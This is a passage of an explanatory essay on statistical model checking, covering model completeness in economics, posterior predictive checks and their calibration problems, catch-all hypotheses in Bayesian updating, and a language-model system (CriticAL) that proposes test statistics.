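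Completeness is an absolute measure in that it doesn't require a rival theory, but it does require an estimate of the best attainable error. That estimate is easiest to get when many people have faced exactly the same situation. Fudenberg and colleagues used an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich valued the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. Each student stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each lottery. The researchers estimated the best attainable error with a lookup table that predicts the average answer for each lottery, and they calculated every error on data not used for fitting.

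The model they tested was cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It adjusts the expected value of a lottery in two ways. The subjective value of money can rise faster or slower than the amount, and a 5% chance can count for more or less than 5%. The average squared errors, with expected value as the baseline, were as follows.

| Prediction rule | Error | Completeness |
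|---|---|---|
| Expected value (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Lookup table (best attainable) | 65.58 | 100% |

Nearly all of the error of 68.43, which looks large next to a baseline of 103.81, comes from different students giving different answers to the same lottery. No rule that uses only the lottery could remove that part of the error.

Low completeness can be equally hard to guess from the raw errors. In another experiment, people tried to write down sequences that looked like tosses of a fair coin, and the task was to predict the eighth toss from the first seven. The best model reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.2492, but the lowest attainable error was 0.2441, so the model was 14% complete and left most of the predictable pattern unexplained.

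### What high completeness leaves open

A model may be nearly complete because it describes people well or because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tried to tell these apart by fitting models to randomly generated valuations of lotteries. They required only that each valuation lie between the lottery's two prizes and that a plainly better lottery have a higher value. They define a model's restrictiveness as its average error on these data divided by the baseline's, so a model that fits everything scores 0 and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

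On the lotteries with only gains, a three-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete but had a restrictiveness of only 0.28. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory, was 27% complete and had a restrictiveness of 0.47. Prospect theory fits the real valuations much better, but some of its advantage comes from being able to fit many valuations that nobody gave.

Completeness is also measured at a model's best-fitting parameters, which nobody knows before seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used the same gain lotteries but drew the parameters from ranges that earlier research had made plausible. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, ordinary expected utility theory kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. This test is more relevant for someone who has to predict the choices of people they have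 not yet observed.

The best attainable error also depends on what information the model uses. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by how they had valued a few other lotteries, the best attainable error fell from about 65.6 to 55.5. In the 92% figure, those differences between people counted as noise. That may be harmless for predicting an average, but it matters for learning what a particular person prefers.

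The score can also change with the situation. A standard model of how people play an unfamiliar game was 97% complete for games in which one move looked much better than the others against an opponent choosing at random, but about 68% complete for two other sets of games. The lottery result comes from lotteries with two outcomes and may not hold for more complicated ones.

A fully complete model can still be wrong about things its predictions don't depend on. This matters for preference learning because what people want can be one of those things. A complete model can also fail when it is used to predict the effect of a change that isn't in the data. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a model fitted to sales data in which prices changed only because firms changed them. Using it to predict the effect of a sales tax means assuming that customers react to a tax as they do to a firm's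 price rise, and no completeness score calculated from those data can test that assumption.

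## Checking a fitted model against the data

A completeness score shows how much of the predictable pattern a model misses, but not which parts. To find those, an analyst can run a posterior predictive check, which means simulating new data from the fitted model and looking for ways the real data differ. The check needs neither a rival model nor an estimate of the best attainable error. It is probably the most widely used check on Bayesian models, according to *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022).

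### Fifty heads and twenty switches

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. The results come in streaks, switching between heads and tails only 20 times. In the analyst's model, the tosses are independent and the coin has the same unknown chance of heads, θ, on every toss. The prior on θ is uniform from 0 to 1.

A posterior predictive check of this model goes as follows.

1. Fit the model. The posterior for θ centres on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.
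2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior, say 0.47.
3. Simulate 100 tosses of a coin with that chance of heads. The result is a replicated data set.
4. Compute a test statistic for the replicated data, meaning a number that captures the feature the analyst wants to check.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and see where the real data's value falls among the simulated ones.

If the statistic is the number of heads, the replicated sets average 50 with a standard deviation of 7, and about 53% of them have at least 50, so the real data look typical. If the statistic is the number of switches, the replicated sets average about 49 with a standard deviation of about 5. The real figure of 20 is almost six standard deviations below that average, and fewer than one replicated set in ten million would have so few switches.

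In symbols, let y be the real data, y_rep a replicated data set and T the test statistic. The predictive distribution averages the predictions of every value of θ, weighted by the posterior:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) × p(θ | y) dθ

The tail probability, or posterior predictive p-value, is the share of replicated data sets that are at least as extreme as the real one:

tail probability = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

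For the switches, where low values are the suspicious ones, the analyst counts the replicated sets at or below the real value instead.

No other value of θ would make the model fit. A coin with chance θ of heads switches between heads and tails 99 × 2θ(1 − θ) times on average, which is at most 49.5. For the average to be 20, θ would have to be about 0.11 or 0.89, and then we would expect about 11 or 89 heads, not 50. A value of θ can match the number of heads or the number of switches, but not both, so the assumption that the tosses are independent must be wrong.

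A model in which each toss repeats the previous result with probability 0.8 would produce about 50 heads and about 20 switches. It would also change the answer to the original question, because streaky tosses carry less information about the long-run share of heads. The uncertainty about that share is roughly 0.1 under this model, so the independent model's figure of 0.05 is too small by about half.

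### Choosing the statistic

The model passes the check on the number of heads because θ was already fitted to that number. If the coin had landed heads 90 times, the posterior would have centred on about 0.89, the replicated sets would have averaged 89 heads, and the real data would have looked typical again. The model would pass this check with almost any data, so passing it is no evidence for the model. Gelman and Shalizi borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, in which a pass counts in a model's favour only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong in the respect being tested.

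The number of heads is still a good statistic for checking a model if fitting the model doesn't force that number to match the data. It showed that the reasoner who allowed only 0.5 and 0.7 had an inadequate model, because neither value could plausibly produce 90 heads.

An analyst therefore has to consider how the model might be wrong and which errors would spoil her conclusions. Gelman and Shalizi recommend designing each statistic to detect one such error. They don't want to reject a model for its own sake, since they built it and know what shortcuts they took.

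They also prefer graphs to tail probabilities. A tail probability shows that something is wrong, while a graph of the real data beside the simulations often shows in which direction. Researchers who model social networks learned this when some of their models produced two groups of simulated networks, neither of them anything like the real network, although the average over both groups matched it on the quantities used in fitting. The simulations showed that these models were wrong before a better one existed.

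### Where the method came from

Irwin Guttman proposed comparing data with the posterior predictive distribution in 1967. George Box suggested a different comparison in 1980, in which the analyst simulates from the model before fitting it:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) × p(θ) dθ

This is a prior predictive check. It can miss a problem if the prior is vague. In the coin example, the flat prior gives as much probability to coins that nearly always land the same way as to coins that are nearly fair, and one-sided coins rarely switch. About a quarter of the data sets simulated from the prior would have 20 switches or fewer, so the real data would pass. Box's check is better at revealing a conflict between the prior and the data. If the prior had put nearly all its probability on values of θ between 0.45 and 0.55, the check would have flagged 90 heads.

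In 1984 Donald Rubin adopted Box's framework but replaced the prior predictive distribution with the posterior one. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, consider the posterior version more practical for diagnosing models. In 1996 Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern let the statistic depend on the parameters as well as the data. An analyst can then compare, for instance, how far the real and replicated data each lie from the values that a particular θ predicts.

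### Two cases from political science

Gelman's research on income and voting, from the previous section, shows how a graph can lead from one model to the next. The first model gave the probability that a survey respondent would vote Republican as

P(Republican) = logit⁻¹( aₛ + b × income )

Here the function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, and income runs from −2 for the poorest of five groups to 2 for the richest. The number aₛ is higher in Republican-leaning states such as Utah than in Democratic ones such as California. The effect of income, b, is the same in every state.

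When graphs showed that the fitted curves missed the survey averages, the researchers replaced b with a separate bₛ for each state. They kept the new model partly because of the size of the differences between states. The differences also followed a pattern, with income having a smaller effect in richer states, whereas a statistical model normally treats its errors as patternless noise.

When the researchers later studied ethnic groups separately, they had to let the curves bend and even change direction. In New York, people in the second income group still seemed to support John McCain much more than those in the groups on either side. The model had smoothed this odd bump in the survey data but not removed it. Gelman and Shalizi say the natural next step would be to look at other surveys, so a check can lead researchers to look for new data as well as a new model.

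The other case concerns redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries. Gelman and Gary King wanted to know how it affected partisan bias in American state legislatures, meaning the extent to which one party held more seats than the other would have won with a similar share of the vote. They began with the standard model for comparing measurements before and after an event. It uses two parallel lines to relate later bias to earlier bias, one for states that had redistricted and one for states that had not. The gap between the lines is the effect of redistricting, so in this model redistricting can only favour one party or the other.

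A graph of the data showed that the lines relating later bias to earlier bias were not parallel. Where there had been no redistricting, a legislature's earlier bias strongly predicted its later bias. After redistricting the line was much flatter, so bias in either direction tended to shrink towards zero. Redistricting therefore mainly made legislatures fairer, rather than helping either party. A model with parallel lines could not have shown this, because it would have averaged a fall in pro-Democratic bias where Democrats had the advantage with a rise where Republicans did.

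In both cases the researchers found the better model because a graph had shown them what was wrong with the old one. A formal comparison of the two redistricting models might have favoured the second just as clearly, but Gelman and Shalizi say the researchers thought of the second only after seeing the graph. But Gelman and Shalizi chose these successes from Gelman's own work, so the examples don't show how often such checks miss a serious fault.

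### Using the data twice

The main technical objection is that a posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, which makes the test too easy to pass. M. J. Bayarri and James Berger made this objection in 2000, as did James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valerie Ventura. A p-value is calibrated if, when the model is correct, it falls below 5% in 5% of data sets, below 10% in 10%, and so on. Posterior predictive p-values are often not calibrated, even with unlimited data, because they bunch around one half.

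*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) shows why with a simple case. Suppose someone measures a quantity several times, the size of the measurement error is known, and the prior for the true value is very wide. The statistic is the distance between the average measurement and the true value. The posterior places the true value near the observed average, and a replicated average falls near that true value, with chance error of the same size in both steps. The observed and replicated distances are therefore equally likely to be the larger, so the tail probability is about one half whatever the measurements were.

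One half is arguably the right answer here, because the prior allowed almost any true value, so no average could have contradicted the model. But the same effect can weaken a check when the data do contradict the model. Hjort and colleagues report that Bayarri and Berger found a tail probability of 0.409 in a case where the data and the model seriously conflicted.

It also makes intermediate tail probabilities hard to interpret. In 1882 Simon Newcomb took 66 measurements of how long light took to travel 7,442 metres, recorded as differences from 24,800 nanoseconds. Most lie between 16 and 40, but one is −2 and another is −44. Gelman and his co-authors used these data in a textbook to check a bell-curve model. The smallest measurement showed that the model did not fit. They then checked whether the middle of the data was lopsided, got a tail probability of 0.26 from 200 simulations, and concluded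 that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues got 0.208 from a million simulations. They object that nobody can call 0.208 unsurprising without knowing how often a correct model would produce a value that low.

Small tail probabilities are safer to rely on. Meng proved in 1994 that, averaged over data simulated from the prior and the model, a correct model gives a tail probability of α or less at most 2α of the time. *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (Cademartori, 2023) explains why. Each value of θ has its own tail probability, and these are calibrated if the model is correct. The posterior predictive version averages them over the posterior, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. The switches result is therefore still strong evidence against the independent-toss model, though the objection undermines confidence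 in models that pass the check.

Cademartori argues that this gets worse as analysts improve their models. Each failed check tends to lead to a larger model with more parameters. Extra parameters usually make the tail probability vary more across the posterior, and the more it varies, the more the averaging pulls it towards one half. He shows that this doesn't always happen, because one term in his calculation can be negative. If he is right, the step-by-step expansion that Gelman and Shalizi recommend leads to models that are harder and harder to reject. Graphical checks have the same problem. An analyst may be pleased that 20% of the simulated plots resemble the real one, when a correct model would have produced a far higher share.

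How much this matters depends on what the check is for. Cademartori distinguishes rejecting a bad model from discovering how to improve it. A test that could tell with perfect accuracy whether a model was true would be the most powerful possible, but a rejection would give the analyst no hint about what to change. A graph with no formal error rate may be much more useful for finding improvements. But the analyst eventually has to stop improving the model and use it, and she then needs to know how hard it was to pass the tests that the model passed.

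Whether such checks count as Bayesian is a separate question from whether they are useful. Gelman and Shalizi note that everyone in the dispute agrees that tail probabilities are worth having, because they let researchers reject a model without naming a specific alternative.

### Fitting on one part and testing on another

The most direct repair is to divide the data. The analyst fits the model to one part, simulates replicated data from it, and compares them with the part she held back:

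p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_held out) | y_fitted )

Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check, and Li and Huggins, working independently, call it a single split predictive check. Moran and colleagues replaced an earlier version that was not calibrated. Both groups prove that the current version is calibrated in large samples, under certain conditions on the statistic.

Moran and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a regression that has 50 observations and 100 coefficients, so it can easily fit noise. A prior that holds the coefficients close to zero prevents this, but a very wide prior doesn't. The test statistic measures how far the observations fall from the model's predictions. With a wide prior, the model passed the ordinary check because it had overfit the same observations used to test it, but it failed the holdout check.

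Splitting the data can also reveal a fault through a statistic that the model fits perfectly. Li and Huggins simulated counts with an average of 2 and a variance about 200 times as large. They fitted a Poisson model, in which the variance always equals the mean, and used the average as the statistic. The ordinary check almost never rejected the model, but the split check rejected it about 90% of the time, because the averages of the two halves differed far more than a Poisson model allows. More data did not raise this rate. When the data varied less than the model predicted, the split check almost never detected the mismatch.

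For such cases, Li and Huggins propose a divided check. The analyst cuts a large data set into many smaller ones, runs a split check on each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model is correct. With enough data, the divided check detected even the subtler faults. But the ordinary check also worked when the statistic was the average of the squared counts, so with that statistic the divided check was unnecessary.

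Newcomb's measurements show that the two kinds of check can find different faults. The table gives two-sided p-values for the bell-curve model, so a value near 0 indicates a poor fit.

| Statistic | Ordinary check | Split check |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.996 | 0.608 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | 0.000 |
| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 |

A bell curve's two parameters are its average and standard deviation, so it passes the ordinary check on both almost perfectly. It fails the split check on standard deviation because the measurement of −44 can fall in only one half, which gives the two halves very different spreads. But the ordinary check detects a problem at the upper end that the split check does not.

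Analysts can also split the data to suit the model's purpose. Li and Huggins fitted a regression to delays among flights leaving New York in 2013. The ordinary check gave a p-value of 0.132, which is no clear sign of misfit. When they fitted the model to the earlier part of the data and tested it on the later part, the p-value was 0.000. The model might be adequate for describing the recorded flights, but not for predicting later ones. They found a similar pattern with an elaborate model of daily births in the United States from 1969 to 1988. It reproduced many of the correlations between births on different days within the period, but failed when they used it to extrapolate.

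Splitting leaves less data for fitting the model. In one simulation, where the observations came in small groups and varied more within each group than the model assumed, the ordinary check did better than every split check. Split checks also become unreliable when the prior is influential. In a test where the true parameter lay towards the edge of the prior, the single split check rejected correct models too often once the prior carried about a tenth of the total information. The divided check did so when the prior carried only a hundredth.

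### Recalibrating the tail probability

Hjort and colleagues keep the ordinary check and change the scale on which the analyst reads it. She simulates many data sets from the prior and the model, fits the model to each one, and computes a tail probability each time. Then she finds how often those tail probabilities are as low as the real one:

calibrated value = P( tail probability of simulated data ≤ tail probability of real data )

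For example, if a correct model would produce a value of 0.208 or less only 3% of the time, the calibrated value is 0.03 and the result is surprising after all. Hjort and colleagues applied the method to the survival of the European dipper, a river bird, and reached somewhat different conclusions from an earlier analysis that used ordinary tail probabilities.

The method requires refitting the model to every simulated data set, which Cademartori considers infeasible for most complex models. The result also depends heavily on the prior, even when the prior hardly affects the posterior. Hjort and colleagues accept this because they regard the check as a test of the model and the prior together.

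Moran and colleagues point out that recalibration corrects how often a check rejects correct models, but doesn't restore the information the check lost by using the data twice. They describe a setting with unlimited data in which recalibrated checks still fail to reject a wrong model, while the holdout check rejects it with probability 1.

### Testing several features at once

Cademartori proposes making the test harder to pass by combining statistics. The resulting joint p-value is the share of replicated data sets that are at least as extreme as the real data on every chosen statistic.

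In one example, 100 observations between 0 and 1 come from a lopsided distribution, with more low values than high ones. The model allows only symmetric distributions, and its one parameter controls how widely they spread. A wide spread matches the low end of the data but puts too many values at the high end, while a narrow spread matches the high end but puts too few at the low end. Few values of the parameter fit both ends, and the posterior concentrates on spreads in between.

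The two statistics were the values below which 5% and 95% of the observations fall. When they were used separately, the strongest possible conclusion was that a correct model would give such a result at most 5.5% of the time. The joint p-value lowered that limit to 0.9%. The coin example had a similar problem, since one bias could explain the heads and a different bias could explain the switches.

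A joint p-value shrinks as the analyst adds statistics, even if the model is correct, so Cademartori derived an upper limit on how often a correct model would give a value that small. Computing this limit requires simulations from the model but no refitting. Adding more statistics weakened the test, however, when the model implied that they would tend to move in opposite directions and each one alone looked unremarkable.

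### Checks that need less imagination

All these repairs still require someone to think of a good statistic. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, object that there are infinitely many statistics, and that choosing well requires statistical insight and some idea of what is wrong with the model. Their alternative starts from a fact about correct models. If we repeatedly draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data with it, fit the model to those data, and draw a parameter from the posterior, the posterior draws have the same distribution as the prior.

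Covington and Miller extend this to everything random in the model. They rewrite each parameter and each observation in terms of numbers between 0 and 1, which they call u-values. If the model is correct, the u-values from a single posterior draw are independent and spread evenly over that range, so the analyst can apply standard tests to any group of them. An extreme u-value for a parameter suggests a poor prior, unevenness among the u-values for the observations suggests the wrong distribution, and dependence between them suggests structure the model leaves out.

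For the coin with θ at 0.5, a computer could give each head a random number from 0.5 to 1 and each tail one from 0 to 0.5. In the streaky data, high numbers would tend to follow high numbers. A routine test for dependence between neighbours would detect this, even if nobody had thought of counting switches.

The method uses all the data and needs only one fit. Because the result depends partly on which posterior draw is tested, Covington and Miller test many draws and combine the p-values with a formula that accounts for the draws all depending on the same data. The combined p-value is only approximately calibrated, though they found it close to the target for thresholds below 5%.

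It can still be hard to tell which assumption is wrong. If a model assumes bell-curve errors and the real errors include huge outliers, the u-values of the observations will look wrong. The outliers will also inflate the parameter for the size of the errors, so its u-value will look wrong too. Covington and Miller report that the strongest signal usually comes from the part of the model that is wrong.

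None of the older repairs has replaced the ordinary check, and nearly thirty years after Meng's proof, Cademartori found no alternative in wide use. He suggests that many of the alternatives work best with simple models and plenty of data, where the ordinary check is least problematic.

### Language models that propose statistics

A language model can also reduce the analyst's work by suggesting what to check. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of GPT-4 the code of a statistical model and a description of the data. The language model writes test statistics as short programs. The system runs each program on the real data and on data simulated from the fitted model, and computes a tail probability. Because one of many statistics may look extreme by chance, the system applies a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.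 The language model then explains the significant results in words.

Language models can make up faults as fluently as they find real ones, and the simulation guards against this. Li and colleagues tested it by pairing data sets with statistical models that were either correct or missing something important, such as a bell curve for data with frequent extreme values. The rate of false alarms stayed in line with the chosen threshold, and at the same rate of false alarms, the system found more of the faults than a fixed set of statistics did. The faults were artificial and of a few standard kinds. The system also computes ordinary posterior predictive p-values, so a statistic that fitting forces to match the data will pass here too.

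Another experiment used made-up data on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The radon level depended on the amount of uranium in the area and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. The data also listed each house's county and soil type, which had no effect. The initial model used only uranium. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five were significant, and four of those correctly identified the difference between floors. Li and colleagues also had a language model criticise the model without any statistical test. The additions it suggested were generic, and a second program that used them to revise the model often added every available variable, including the irrelevant ones.

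The fifth significant criticism was that the model failed to reproduce the range of radon levels. This was true, but it did not indicate that the missing variable was the floor, and the revising program added variables indiscriminately in response.

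## Can Bayesian updating detect that every hypothesis is wrong?

A posterior predictive check is done outside Bayes' rule, by an analyst who has to choose a statistic, run the simulations and judge the result. Many Bayesians would rather detect that every hypothesis is wrong through the updating itself. The obvious way is to add a hypothesis, "none of the above", and watch whether its posterior probability rises.

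### Adding "none of the above" to the list

The reasoner who considered only 0.5 and 0.7 ended up almost certain of 0.7 after 90 heads in 100 tosses. Suppose this reasoner had instead given a prior of 0.01 to a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and split the rest evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. The probability of 90 heads can't be calculated from "none of the above" alone, so the reasoner also has to decide how the coin might behave if neither stated hypothesis is true. One simple choice is to spread the catch-all's probability evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1.

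Under this catch-all, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so 90 heads has a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. Under the 0.7 hypothesis, the probability of exactly 90 heads is about 1.17 in a million, roughly 8,460 times smaller. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of 0.01 to 0.495 gives posterior odds of about 171 to 1, so the catch-all's posterior probability is 99.4%. Any prior for the catch-all above about 1 in 17,000 would have made it more probable than not.

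The table shows what the same reasoner would conclude from other results.

| Result of 100 tosses | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0.7 | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 90 heads | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 70 heads | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| 50 heads, 50 switches | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50 heads, 20 switches | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

The catch-all works as intended in the first three results. It receives most of the posterior probability when neither stated hypothesis fits the number of heads, and becomes less probable when one of them does. But the last two rows are identical, even though a fair coin would almost never switch between heads and tails only 20 times. The tosses are independent under both stated hypotheses and under every chance of heads in the catch-all, so their order still doesn't affect the posterior.

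The reasoner could add another hypothesis, in which each toss repeats the previous result with an unknown probability that has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The streaky tosses are about 15 million times as probable under this hypothesis as under a fair coin, so even with a small prior it would end up with nearly all the posterior. But the reasoner can add it only after thinking of streaks.

A neutral catch-all hypothesis, one that gives every possible sequence of 100 tosses the same probability, can never gain on the fair coin. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, so each gets probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is exactly what the fair coin gives it. To gain from streaks, a hypothesis has to make streaky sequences more probable than others, which leaves less probability for the others.

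In general, the likelihood of a catch-all is a weighted average of the likelihoods of everything it contains:

P(D | none of the above) = sum over the unlisted hypotheses h of P(D | h) × P(h | none of the above)

To compute this, the reasoner has to list the hypotheses that were left out and give each a weight. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if somebody could calculate the catch-all's likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior by more than a small amount. In the coin example, including it lowered the posterior probability of the 0.7 hypothesis from near certainty to 0.6%.

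### Implausible hypotheses and unconceived ones

A reasoner can consider a hypothesis very implausible without ruling it out. The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed that surprising data can make such a hypothesis probable. Suppose the reasoner gives a two-headed coin a prior probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between a coin with a 0.5 probability of heads and one with a 0.7 probability. After 20 heads in a row, the posterior probability of the two-headed coin is about 0.25%. After 37 heads it is above 50%, and after 50 it is about 99%.

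Bayesian updating handles the two-headed coin well, and it explains much of what people do when they become suspicious. A tiny prior delays the conclusion that the coin has two heads without preventing it. But updating can reach that conclusion only if the two-headed coin was one of the hypotheses from the start, with a specified likelihood.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls theories that nobody has yet thought of "unconceived alternatives". The history of science gives some reason to expect them, since scientists have often not thought of the theory that later replaced their own. An astronomer puzzled by Mercury's orbit in 1860 could not have given general relativity even a small prior, because the theory did not yet exist.

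Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace the philosophical use of a catch-all hypothesis to Abner Shimony, who proposed it in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind and suggested giving it no numerical prior. John Earman wrote in 1992 that a new theory is "shaven off" from the catch-all, taking its initial probability from there and leaving the older theories' probabilities unchanged.

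Earman objected that later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities. If the catch-all begins at 1% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth starts at about 1 in 100,000, however good it is. He also doubted that shaving off describes a scientific revolution, in which the new theory may be radically different from the old ones.

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate their own version, open-minded Bayesianism, with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five test positive. This result favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to 1, yet even a careless kitchen would produce it only about 3 times in 10,000. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and would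 be positive whatever she tested. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, given the results.

Standard updating has no step for what she just did, since the contaminated strips had no place on her original list. Wenmackers and Romeijn supply one by giving the catch-all a prior τ and writing x for the probability it gives the data, without putting a number on either. The posterior of a listed hypothesis is then

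P(hᵢ | D) = (1 − τ) × P(hᵢ) × P(D | hᵢ) / ( (1 − τ) × S + τ × x )

where P(hᵢ) is its prior among the listed hypotheses and S is the sum of prior times likelihood over all of them. Nobody can evaluate this, but the unknowns cancel when one listed hypothesis is divided by another. When the inspector adds the contaminated strips, she gives them a prior after the fact, perhaps from base rates, and scales the other hypotheses down so that the ratios between them stay the same.

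Because τ has no value, Earman's worry about shrinking priors doesn't arise. But the inspector never learns how probable any hypothesis is, only how it compares with the others on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept this limitation. Their catch-all is wide enough to include failures of independence, such as five dishes made with mayonnaise from the same infected bowl, but it doesn't indicate that the inspector should consider them.

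They also treat the decision to introduce a new theory as outside their model. They say it will typically follow from evidence that is very improbable under every current hypothesis, and that a formal score might guide the decision. So open-minded Bayesianism explains how to update after someone has extended the list of hypotheses, but noticing that the list is inadequate is still model checking.

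Setting priors after seeing the data can favour hypotheses tailored to that data. After 100 tosses, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, against about 8 in 10³¹ for a fair coin, so it would end up more probable even with a prior of one in a billion. After its next wrong prediction, someone could propose another hypothesis of the same kind. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will merge with those of the true hypothesis once that hypothesis is on the list. The paper offers a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee. A new hypothesis gets no more credit for past data than the reasoner's own past predictions earned, so it can gain only by predicting new data better.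 This blocks the tailor-made hypotheses, but it would also stop the five positive tests from counting in favour of contaminated strips, so the inspector would have to test something else.

### Making the list enormous

Another response is to start with a hypothesis space so large that nothing plausible is missing. Statisticians do this with nonparametric models, which let a distribution or a curve take almost any shape instead of describing it with a few parameters. The reasoner in our earlier example assumed a single bell curve when the data came from two. A nonparametric model could learn the two-humped shape from the data, even if no one had thought of it.

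With enough data, the posterior is guaranteed to concentrate around the true distribution, provided the prior gives suitable weight to distributions near it and the observations arise as the model assumes. But Gelman and Shalizi point out that all nonparametric models still make assumptions, such as conditional independence, that are hard to defend except as approximations. In the coin example, a prior spread over every chance of heads covers every distribution a single toss could have, since a toss has only two outcomes. The model still can't register streaks, because it assumes the tosses are independent given the chance of heads.

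Gelman and Shalizi also raise a technical problem with nonparametric models, which have infinitely many dimensions. In an ordinary model with a few parameters and plenty of data, a 95% posterior interval usually contains the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. This can fail in a nonparametric model, so analysts can't accept its uncertainty estimates without checking them. Gelman and Shalizi still favour wider use of nonparametric models, but they say that a prior covering every model compatible with what researchers know would be a mess that nobody could work with or interpret.

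A universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, goes further by including every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Each program computes the probability of the next observation from the previous ones. Its prior is roughly 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in binary digits, so shorter programs get more weight but every program gets some. The hypotheses then include streaks, contaminated test strips and any other pattern a program can describe.

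The guarantee follows from one line of algebra. The mixture of all the programs includes the true one, with weight 2⁻ᴸ, so

probability of the data under the mixture ≥ 2⁻ᴸ × probability of the data under the true program

If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the log-probability that the mixture assigns to the data can never fall more than 1,000 bits below the true program's, however much data arrives. Over a million observations, that is an average of at most 0.001 bits per observation.

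This still assumes that a program can describe the process that produces the data. If none can, the inequality still holds for every program on the list, but it means only that the mixture predicts almost as well as the best of them. Gelman and Shalizi make the same complaint about theorems in learning theory that assume nothing about the data. Those theorems show that Bayesian predictions will, in retrospect, have done almost as well as the best individual model, but they don't show whether that model was any good or will keep working.

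The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Suppose that in some language the program for a streaky coin is 100 binary digits longer than the program for a fair one. If the coin repeats its last result 80% of the time, each toss provides about 0.28 binary digits of evidence for streaks, so it takes about 360 tosses for the streaky hypothesis to become as probable as the fair one. An analyst who counted how often the result switched between heads and tails would have been suspicious within 100 tosses.

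Nobody can run the calculation, because it would require knowing which programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Practical approximations limit the length and running time of the programs, so they can again leave out the true hypothesis.

### The agent and the scientist who employs it

In 2013 the *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology* published Gelman and Shalizi's paper with five commentaries and a rejoinder. The exchange is still a good guide to the dispute, partly because the participants agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

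Gelman and Shalizi's central argument is the principal–agent problem described earlier, in which a scientist relies on an agent that only updates and is certain that the truth is on its list. Gelman and Shalizi write that however many models they think of, there are always others they hadn't thought of and couldn't dismiss in advance. The scientist therefore has to check whether the agent's conclusions are badly wrong, and can't do so by asking the agent for more of them. Gelman and Shalizi call this checking non-Bayesian because the agent can't do it by conditioning.

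Gelman and Shalizi report meeting Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in how well their models fitted, because they thought a Bayesian model is subjective and so can't or shouldn't be tested. Mark Schervish gives a more careful argument in a 1995 textbook. If your list contains every distribution you are willing to consider, you can't reject the whole list without giving up on probability models altogether. If you are willing to consider others, you should add them and update. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can hope to write down such a list, so the advice is useless in practice.

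They add that scientists find fault with a theory even when it has no rival. By 1900, the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies had made clear that Newtonian physics had serious problems, though relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

### Two Bayesian replies

Kruschke replied that a posterior predictive check is useful for noticing a problem, but that the analyst should then write down a larger model and estimate it by Bayes' rule. He considers the intermediate step of computing a tail probability unnecessary and often misleading.

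Kruschke gave two examples using simulated data. In the first, 50 points follow a gently curved line with a few outliers, and the analyst fits a straight line with bell-curve errors. The curvature is visible on a graph. To measure it, Kruschke added up how far the two end points lie above the line and subtracted the same quantity for the two middle points. The tail probability for this statistic was 0.116, so the check did not reject the straight line. He then fitted a larger model with a term for curvature and errors that allow outliers. In that model, the curvature term had a 95% probability of lying between 0.201 and 0.258, far from zero.

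In the second example, the fitted model was the one that had generated the data. Kruschke looked at the graph for something odd, found an apparent twist in the outliers, and built a statistic to measure it. The tail probability was 0.032, low enough to reject the correct model by the usual convention.

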